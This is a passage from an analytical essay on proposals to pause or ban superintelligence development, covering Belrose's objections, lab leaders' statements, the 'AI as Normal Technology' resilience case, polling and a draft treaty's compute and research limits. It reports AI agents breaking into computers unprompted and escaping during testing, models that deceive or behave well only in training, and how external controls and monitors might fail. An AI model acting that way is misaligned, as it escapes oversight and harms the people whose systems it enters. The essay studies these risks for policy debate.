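Belrose's second objection was that a pause would harm the research it was supposed to help. Safety researchers learn by testing ideas on models, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. Under the letter's terms, they could have experimented only on models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could "already align pretty well". She compared a pause with the years before 2020, when there were no general-purpose models worth studying and researchers relied mostly on theory. She thought this theoretical work achieved very little and may have left the field with false ideas.

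One reply is that researchers were still far from understanding GPT-4, so six more months with it would have been useful. A laboratory can also test safety methods without training its most powerful model. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* quotes OpenAI as saying that it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it carried out "smaller-scale training and evaluations".

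Still, later evidence gives Belrose considerable support. GPT-4 could not have planned and carried out the break-ins of 2026, so nobody could have learned about that kind of failure by studying it. Results from small models may also mislead. Anthropic gave a team of AI agents an open problem in safety research, how to train a strong model using a weaker supervisor. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, but their result "didn't transfer cleanly" to models of the size Anthropic sells. This is only one experiment, but Belrose predicted this kind of failure for research confined to weaker systems.

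Her optimism about alignment has fared worse. She argued that developers can read and change everything inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain, and that training would almost surely weaken any secret plan to harm people. One commenter replied that researchers could not yet distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that has learned to behave well only in training. Researchers still cannot reliably tell them apart. They have had three more years and far stronger models to study, yet OpenAI's chief scientist believes that no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Safety research may need access to new models, but that access has not been enough for it to keep up with them.

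The objection is about timing. A pause is most useful for research when models are capable enough to show the dangerous behaviour but not yet capable enough to succeed at it. On that view, March 2023 was too early, and the case for a pause is much stronger now. Some proposals would therefore tie a pause to test results instead of a date. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper proposing one such scheme, cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is a stronger consensus than the letter had, although experts could still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous enough to require a pause.

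### Who would stop, and who would carry on

The third objection was that a pause would not stop the least cautious researchers. Belrose expected any realistic pause to cover only some countries. These researchers would then work for laboratories elsewhere, perhaps remotely, and illegal laboratories might rent computers abroad. Law-abiding firms would look for loopholes, such as building a model smaller than GPT-4 but more efficient. She would have opposed a worldwide pause too, because she thought the power needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny.

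The institute answered that only a few developers could train such systems, and that six months was too short for others to catch up. The first claim still holds to some extent, since frontier training remains expensive. The second looks doubtful, given Scher and colleagues' estimate that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind. But the letter asked all key developers to pause, not just the careful ones, with governments stepping in if necessary, so this objection applies mainly to a pause that falls short of what the signatories wanted. Belrose would say that the pause they wanted is unlikely.

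Felstead (2026) warns that antitrust law, which forbids competitors from colluding, might prevent AI laboratories from coordinating a pause. Government involvement may therefore be necessary even if every laboratory wants to slow down.

### Support from the laboratories, with conditions

In January 2026 the heads of two leading AI laboratories, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, said publicly that they would like to go more slowly. Both were at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, where a Bloomberg interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause to let regulation and society catch up if every other big AI company was willing to pause too. He replied, "I think so" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

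Hassabis and Amodei also appeared together, in a discussion transcribed by the World Economic Forum. Hassabis thought a "slightly slower pace" might help society get the change right, but said it would take coordination. Amodei thought AI might surpass humans at everything within one or two years, and wished it would take the five to ten years Hassabis expected. When the moderator pointed out that he could just slow down, Amodei answered that rival countries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He thought that if the United States stopped selling those countries chips, he and Hassabis could work out the rest between themselves.

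Hassabis was answering a hypothetical question and Amodei was explaining why he would not slow down, so neither was endorsing the 2023 letter. Anthropic made a firmer statement that June in *When AI builds itself*, writing that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less and would mostly change which company was in front. It also wanted any agreement to specify what would start the pause, what would end it and who would decide. The 2023 letter had asked for an immediate start but had not specified what would allow training to resume or who would judge. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) rejects the premise that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful system.

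In July Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement by laboratory employees. Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* reports that the statement asks the American government to help develop the tools for slowing down AI development, but does not ask any company to slow down yet. Hassabis proposed a standards body the same month. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports that the body would examine new models 30 days before launch, and that laboratories could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks.

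By September the conditions were less prominent. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development in a nine-hour span one Saturday. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list Altman and Musk among those who agreed, but point out that the laboratories could slow down at any time and that competition and profit discourage it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, gave some reason to doubt the companies' sincerity when he noted that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits, a much milder measure than a pause.

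The value of conditional support depends on what the laboratories would do if the condition were met. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do. In that game, a promise to stop if everyone else stops is worthless without penalties, because each player does best by continuing while the others stop. But if Hassabis and Amodei would rather stop together than win the race, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game, and each may need only reliable evidence that the others have stopped. In its essay, Anthropic calls the incentive to defect secretly "enormous" and notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, which suggests that penalties would be needed as well.

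## The case for resilience and ordinary regulation instead of bans

Belrose opposed a pause because she thought it would make a catastrophe more likely. Other critics want governments to focus instead on making society better able to withstand whatever goes wrong with AI. The most developed version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed most of life over decades while people remained in charge. They don't think AI is trivial or harmless.

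They want governments to aim for resilience, meaning stronger defences and faster recovery, and to reject nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can have powerful AI. These policies include export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on publishing a model's weights. A general ban on superintelligence goes further than any of these, and some of their objections to nonproliferation do not apply to it.

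### Capability, power and time

People who fear a takeover usually argue that a system far more capable than humans at nearly everything could defeat them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that what matters is power, "the ability to modify one's environment", and that capability does not bring power automatically. Modern humans are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep rising indefinitely, but they think people can still keep AI systems from acquiring enough power to cause a catastrophe. Those who fear a takeover expect that to fail and rely on alignment instead.

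The distinction is useful, but some capabilities are themselves ways of getting power. A system that is good at breaking into computers doesn't need anyone to grant it access, and in the break-ins of 2026 nobody had. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is partly a forecast. They doubt that AI will ever be much more capable than people who have AI to help them. In particular, they predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. (The second prediction is narrow. Talking people into small donations to charity would not count against it, since people often give willingly.)

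The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the main reply from people who expect fast progress, argues that there is no reason for the limit to lie at the human level. Forecasting has improved several times since the 1980s, as researchers identified unusually good forecasters and then found better ways to combine their judgements. Someone writing in 1980 might have thought that no one could forecast better than professional pundits.

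Narayanan and Kapoor also expect society to have time to react. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and organisations then have to change how they work before it has much effect. After Edison opened his first central power station, nearly forty years passed before electricity clearly showed up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. A sepsis detection tool made by Epic, a medical software company, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Even popular products may be used only lightly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

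If AI's dangers come mainly from its use, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, regulators should have years to notice problems and respond. This argument doesn't assume that the models themselves improve slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned that readers who had adopted their view after the disappointing release of GPT-5 might have misunderstood it.

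### Control without solved alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems may pursue aims nobody intended, but they would put most defences outside the model. An operator can limit a system's access to what its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit. Regulators introduced circuit breakers for share trading after the "flash crash" of 2010, to which automated trading probably contributed. Simpler and more reliable AI systems could also supervise more capable ones.

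Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary caution to filter out badly misaligned systems. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. This works less well for a system that behaves properly until it has enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They treat it as an engineering problem in which the defender has the advantage, because the defender can examine the system's internals. Belrose had a similar hope, but defenders have so far realized little of this advantage.

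The AI Futures Project considers such controls valuable for systems near human level but hopeless against much stronger ones. It compares them to ordinary computer security, which keeps out common criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence service. An agency facing such an opponent must also worry whether its own staff are loyal, which is roughly the alignment problem. The project also doubts that organisations are as careful as Narayanan and Kapoor assume. In 2025 the social network X released an update of its chatbot, Grok, that called itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took it down, then put it back, and millions of people kept asking it for facts.

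### Is the danger too speculative to act on?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements showed which. They think an estimate that nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening within a decade is different, because it mostly reflects uncertainty about how events will unfold, which no observation could resolve today.

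They also reject calculations that multiply the probability of a takeover by the loss it would cause, because nobody has a record of similar events or a precise model from which to work out the probability. They want governments to fund research that reduces the uncertainty, and not to limit people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject".

The AI Futures Project answers that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. The Project also recalls that in early March 2020, some commentators thought fears of a global COVID-19 pandemic rested on too many unproven assumptions to take seriously. Governments have to choose a policy while they are uncertain, and acting as if the risk were zero is also a bet. The asteroid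 isn't a very good comparison either. Astronomers could find out years in advance whether it would hit, and observing it didn't make an impact more likely. Much of the decisive evidence about superintelligence would come from building more capable systems, which is what worries people.

Daniel Castro makes the argument more bluntly. He works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose donors have included large technology companies. In a December 2025 article in The Dispatch, he argued that proposals to ban superintelligence rest on speculation and that governments should monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems instead. According to ITIF's summary, today's systems are "powerful tools, not autonomous threats", a ban would weaken the economy and national security, and countries that restrict inquiry fall behind. Inside Telecom's *Banning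 Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* quotes him calling AI "knowledge applied through computation" and "not a mystical force".

The donors' interests are a reason to check this argument carefully, but they don't refute it. Its description of today's systems is out of date, now that AI agents have broken into other companies' computers without being told to. The description was also a weak answer to advocates of a ban, who mostly worry about systems that don't exist yet. Cambridge's experience with recombinant DNA suggests that the claim about countries falling behind is too general.

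### Would limits concentrate power?

Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation would be hard to enforce and harmful where it succeeded. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, thousands of products will depend on those models, and one flaw will affect them all. Computer worms spread so widely in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Only those companies' researchers would have the deep access that safety work needs. And a society that relied on keeping AI scarce would be badly prepared if someone stole a model or discovered a cheap way to train one.

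The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) estimates that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions gain little time. A government that wanted more time would have to control which models companies release, and perhaps eventually which research they share. The United States once tried to limit encryption in this way by restricting exports, proposing compulsory "backdoors" for the government, and opening a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later executive decisions undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

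This is a good objection to licensing and to limits on release. The restrictions on new Anthropic and OpenAI models in 2026, for example, left some customers with capabilities that others could not get. The objection applies less to a universal ban, because no company would own the forbidden system. The AI Futures Project argues that an agreement between countries to slow down would reduce both the risk of misalignment and the concentration of power. But enforcing the agreement might require surveillance, which could concentrate power in governments instead.

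Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, which made nuclear weapons somewhat controllable. But according to an essay in the online magazine Persuasion, AI does have such bottlenecks, though perhaps only for a few more years. Most cutting-edge chip designs come from one American company, Nvidia, and the data centres that train powerful models use as much electricity as small cities, so satellites can find them. Both sides may be partly right, since inspectors have a fair chance of finding the largest training runs but can do little about a model's capabilities once its weights are public.

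In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor propose three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention, which needs an especially strong justification. Such an intervention acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency order. They were writing mainly about misuse, where restrictions on developers are meant to stop criminals from using their products. In a takeover, the developer would have created the danger, and a law that a legislature debated and passed would not bypass normal government. By their criteria, a statutory ban on building superintelligence may be less extraordinary than an executive order blocking the release of a chatbot, although it would still act on anticipated harm.

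### The measures they offer instead

Narayanan and Kapoor want a good deal of regulation. They point to self-driving cars, where American authorities set standards, gathered evidence and could revoke a company's licence. Cruise took more risks than its competitor Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. They concede that regulation worked less well for social media, where harms were hard to trace to particular products and regulators were slow.

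Ordinary regulation of AI would require developers of high-stakes systems to be open about them and to report serious incidents. Auditors would examine systems before release and at intervals afterwards, and the law would protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. Making companies liable for harm would give them a reason to prevent it, though Narayanan and Kapoor note that causes can be hard to prove and that fear of lawsuits may discourage useful work. Liability is also limited as a safeguard against AI takeover, because nobody could collect damages after one.

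Much of the programme hardly affects AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor want schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to get help finding weaknesses in their computer systems, partly with AI, and they want "bug bounties" (rewards for reporting such weaknesses) to cover more than technology companies' products. Governments could guard against engineered diseases by improving the screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try to get around these protections. All of this would help even against attackers who never used AI. But defenders would need strong AI too. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* makes the same point about medicine, since the AI that could design a deadly virus might also produce a vaccine quickly.

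Resilience is attractive because it should work under many assumptions about the future. Narayanan and Kapoor sort their resilience measures into four groups. They expect three to help whatever AI turns out to be: protecting institutions such as the free press, building expertise and transparency, and setting up direct defences such as early warning systems. The fourth group includes releasing model weights openly and encouraging competition among developers. They admit that these measures might make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course, but nobody can recall published weights. The fourth group therefore looks like a mistake by their own standard, since they prefer policies that do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

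The other three groups pass that test easily, but a government could adopt them and still ban superintelligence, so they don't count against a ban. To show that resilience should replace a ban, supporters of resilience must also argue that a ban would fail or concentrate power.

Resilience measures also need governments to carry them out. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that American policy on resilience has been underwhelming, and that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing rules, which both camps support. They say this is because resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a company. Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also wants resilience at the core of national AI strategy. But in November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan,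 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still called it the most neglected defence. Opponents of a ban often make an unfair comparison between a ban as governments would actually enforce it and resilience as governments ought to provide it.

### Common ground between the two camps

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three people who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence. The statement grew out of a workshop where participants from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none.

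They agreed that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would not let current systems control critical infrastructure or government decisions. They wanted independent audits during and after training, and they thought that rapid AI improvement in secret could be catastrophic. These measures are not a ban, but they go considerably further than most governments require.

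Their remaining disagreement is mostly about "strong AGI", which they defined roughly as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and cheaper. Both sides thought AI would be a normal technology until then. They also agreed that it would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within a decade, and Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would have failed in that case. The *AI 2027* side gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor have also conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

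One of these points of agreement already looks doubtful. The signatories expected that, before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool and would not work on its own for long periods. Within months, Anthropic's models were completing twelve-hour software tasks.

Narayanan repeated the concession in a July 2026 lecture, published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it, because he does not expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work. He may well be right about jobs, but a laboratory milestone could lead to a takeover before the labour market had changed at all.

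He and Kapoor have since founded a nonprofit, STABL, which will try to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues think most tests mislead because they use tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI has improved fastest. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This is useful evidence against an imminent intelligence explosion, but the result is early and the models keep changing. Much AI research is also easy to check, since researchers can measure whether a new training method produces a better model.

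Some people reject the framework but agree with its conclusion. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a technology's effects can be gradual at first and still differ from those of earlier technologies. The post still opposes slowing down, because adversaries would keep improving their offensive capabilities while the West's defences fell behind.

### Has adoption been slow?

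The economy-wide evidence from 2026 mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about AI's economic effects, though he thinks its dangers are abnormal. As Narayanan and Kapoor summarise his evidence, economic growth had been average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. In November the historian Lee Vinsel, who writes the newsletter How to Think About Technology, said that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

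Averages can hide the most aggressive adopters, though. The AI Futures Project argues that these users set the pace and often don't wait for their institutions. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which lawyers' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These older figures count anyone who uses AI at all, so they are compatible with small economic effects, but they show that professionals in careful fields can adopt a new tool quickly.

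The adopters most relevant to a takeover are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories have the skills to use their own models immediately, and few rules prevent them from doing so. In July, Narayanan told an audience of AI researchers that their field was the first to face the question of how to adapt. Military use is harder to judge, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave it out of their analysis because much of it is classified.

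They also concede in their 2026 essay that a criminal can misuse AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. A system that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's agents did, does not have to wait for customers either. Slow adoption therefore gives society time to deal with AI's effects on work, medicine and the courts, but little protection against a takeover that begins inside a laboratory.

### Surviving the first serious failure

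The case for resilience depends on people surviving the first serious failure and correcting its cause, because incident reports, liability and defences improve with experience. The July 2026 break-in was a failure that people could survive and learn from. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* that the AI reached four accounts and that researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable.

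Suppose that survivable failures are nineteen times as common as unsurvivable ones. The first failure then has a 95% chance of being survivable. If nobody fixes the underlying fault, each later failure carries the same 5% risk of being unsurvivable, and the chance of surviving fourteen failures is 0.95<sup>14</sup>, or about 49%. Early warnings help only if people act on them, and the neglect that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is a reason to doubt that they will.

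The calculation also assumes that the ratio stays the same. It could improve as defences get stronger, or worsen as AI systems become more capable and better at hiding what they do. The AI Futures Project fears a world in which "we get exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all". Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that an AI system would need a great deal of power to cause an unsurvivable failure, and that people need not give it that power. If they are right, a ban would prevent little more than ordinary precautions would. But if a system can take that power for itself, the defences have to work the first time, and resilience loses its main advantage over prevention.

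## The 2025 call for a prohibition and the draft treaty that bans research

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, published the shorter and more demanding *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the 2023 letter, it sets conditions for ending the halt, but it gives no end date, so the prohibition could last for decades.

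More than 71,000 people have signed the call, including about 5,000 through the campaign group Ekō. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among the first signatories. Others were Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, an adviser to the Pope, Prince Harry, and Mike Mullen, once the highest-ranking American military officer. Most of these people know no more about AI than other educated adults, so their signatures are evidence of political support and not of the danger.

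The signatories disagree about what they signed. Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a demand for a global ban and a halt to superintelligence research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he thought a reasonable version would forbid only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating a superintelligence, and would hardly affect AI development for the next few years.

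All three readings fit the text, because "development" can mean the last step or everything that leads up to it. The vagueness probably helped to attract signatures, but a legislator would have to choose one. The definition of superintelligence is also loose. The statement defines it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release requires only "most". The legal scholar Simon Chesterman doubts that a law could easily define such a threshold. In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), he also warns that a prohibition may drive the work underground or offshore, though he notes that countries have managed to draw red lines around human cloning and biological and chemical weapons.

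### What Americans want

Along with the statement, the Future of Life Institute released *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. About 64% thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. Only 5% supported unregulated development, which the institute called the status quo.

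Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted 5 from 100, but this is unsound because a person who wants strict rules may still want American companies to win. In its full analysis, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that nearly three quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Most also expected someone to develop superhuman AI anyway, and few thought that AI as good as human experts would quickly lead to it. Many respondents evidently favour caution without believing in an intelligence explosion.

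Poll results a year later look contradictory. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported that 68% of voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64% held that view, and *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems.

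These answers are compatible if people want AI in general to develop more slowly and superintelligence not to be built. The safest conclusion is that a majority wants more restraint than there is now. Support for milder measures is higher still. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others. Support for a ban could shrink once its opponents start advertising its drawbacks.

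All these polls are American. The statement does not specify whose buy-in counts, although a superintelligence would affect people in every country.

### Could the prohibition ever end?

The statement also doesn't name anyone to judge whether scientists agree. A government could poll AI researchers, but the result would depend on whom it asked, since many of those who know most about frontier systems work for companies that want to build them. In the 2023 survey of researchers, at least half put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5% or more. A consensus that the risk was below, say, 1% would require those researchers to change their minds or leave the field.

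In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would put a prohibition into practice. They suggest several conditions for ending it. Alignment researchers would need a record, over several years, of solving the problems they set out to solve, and would have to agree that their methods work. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build the AI. World leaders might also want unemployment or the concentration of power addressed first. These conditions are clearer than "broad scientific consensus", but each one added makes the ban harder to lift.

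Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last perhaps decades, and think five years might be too short. Some AI companies hope to finish alignment research much sooner by having AI systems do it. Scher and colleagues call this plan an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and systems strong enough to solve it may not be trustworthy.

The greatest difficulty is evidence, because researchers cannot fully test whether a method controls a superintelligence without building something close to one, which the law would forbid. Belrose's objection to the 2023 pause applies with more force here, because the halt would be much longer. The draft treaty would still let researchers study existing models and train small ones, and its technical authority could approve larger runs for safety evaluations. The authority could therefore raise the limit a little, see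 whether alignment methods still worked, and raise it again. This process might produce a consensus, but decades of work on models that everyone agrees are too weak to be dangerous are unlikely to.

The standard of safety also matters a great deal. In his comment for the launch, Bengio wanted systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". No scientist could certify that a superintelligence, or even a car, meets that standard.

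### The draft treaty's limits on training and chips

The draft forbids member countries to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It also forbids them to permit work that materially advances towards it. Nobody could safely test a system for that capability, so enforcement does not depend on the definition. Instead, anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build a superintelligence. This avoids disputes about what a system can do, but it would treat a company that only trained too large a chatbot as if it had intended to endanger humanity.

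The limits apply to the FLOP used in a training run and to the number of chips in one place. Scher and colleagues count chips in "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia processor.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Illegal |
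| Training with 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP or more, but below those limits | Needs advance approval and uses only methods on an official list |
| Training with less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Free |
| Keeping chips worth more than 16 H100s together | Legal only at a declared site that inspectors monitor |
| Running existing models | Legal |

A developer who wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to hand over the code and give inspectors access to all the data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then each have to approve the run in writing.

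Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip limit would affect few private individuals. It also fits the training limits. At a realistic speed, 16 of these chips perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. A hidden cluster of that size would reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations in a week but would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>.

Countries would have 120 days to find and register every larger cluster. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 chips, but that the search may become quite difficult below 100. The treaty would rely on sales records, compulsory reporting and informers to find small clusters. New chips are easier to follow because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors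 would track each AI chip from the factory to a monitored site.

Owners could keep their chips and go on selling access to existing models. Inspectors would use cameras and measurements of power use, or rerun some of the declared work, to check what the chips were doing. They could also insist on slow cables between the chips, because training a model involves moving far more data between chips than running one does. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

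An Executive Council would govern the treaty by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Other countries could suggest amendments, but an amendment would bind them as soon as the two council members agreed on it. A member state could request a surprise inspection of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours, but the council would have to approve it. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection of their own territory, although they are the countries most able to cheat. Scher and colleagues expect both to rely on their own spies as well.

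A country leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large clusters and chip-making equipment. As a last resort, the draft authorises sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes against any country that tries to build a superintelligence, including those that have left or never joined. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

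### What researchers could no longer do

Berg and his colleagues had asked biologists to hold off on a few kinds of experiment. Articles VIII and IX of the draft treaty restrict whole lines of research:

- methods for training general-purpose AI that would make it much more capable, or would greatly reduce the computation it needs
- ways of spreading training across many small sites, or of otherwise getting round the training limits
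- advances in the manufacture of AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The treaty's authority would have a Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, to sort this work into two classes. Researchers could continue "controlled" work if they let the division monitor and review it. They would have to stop "prohibited" work, and governments could not allow anyone to fund, supervise, teach or publish it. In the United States, such a rule would also be subject to the constitutional protection of speech. The division could redraw the boundaries as the field changed, and researchers could ask it to, but either the United States or China could veto a change. In urgent cases, the authority's director could widen the boundaries immediately for thirty days.

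Each country would set its own penalties. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or now worked on closely related ones. The division would track where these researchers were employed, and the two governments would place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Informers and their families would get asylum. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. They also recommend offering scientists other work, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. The official list of training methods provides another check,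 since an unfamiliar method in a medium-sized run would suggest forbidden research.

These measures are least likely to detect the work that could most undermine the treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a different approach to machine intelligence. The draft also lets the division restrict such approaches, including ones modelled on the brain, but officials could not realistically interview everyone who might think of one.

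Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They hope the ban would do negligible harm outside AI, but accept that it might have to be fairly broad within the field. The draft treaty encourages work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling.

This hope seems too optimistic. A ban on better AI chips would slow every science that uses them, including the ones the draft encourages. General methods are also hard to distinguish from applications in advance. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from Google researchers working on machine translation. An official reading their proposal in 2017 might well have classed it as a permitted application.

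### Why a compute limit alone would not last

Scher and colleagues include a ban on research in their draft treaty because a limit on computation weakens as methods improve. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 in five years, and a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would then permit a model that would take about 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today.

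The authority could lower the limit to compensate, but it would have to lower the chip limit as well. After two years, 16 chips would do the work of 144, so the authority would have to cut the allowance to fewer than two chips to keep the danger constant. Before long, inspectors would be looking for single processors in people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is partly why they propose a ban on research.

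The last column of the table gives the time until a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the largest that needs no permission, can match what a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP achieves today. That time depends heavily on the rate.

| Improvement per year | Gain after five years | Time until an unsupervised run matches today's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7.6 times | 11 years |
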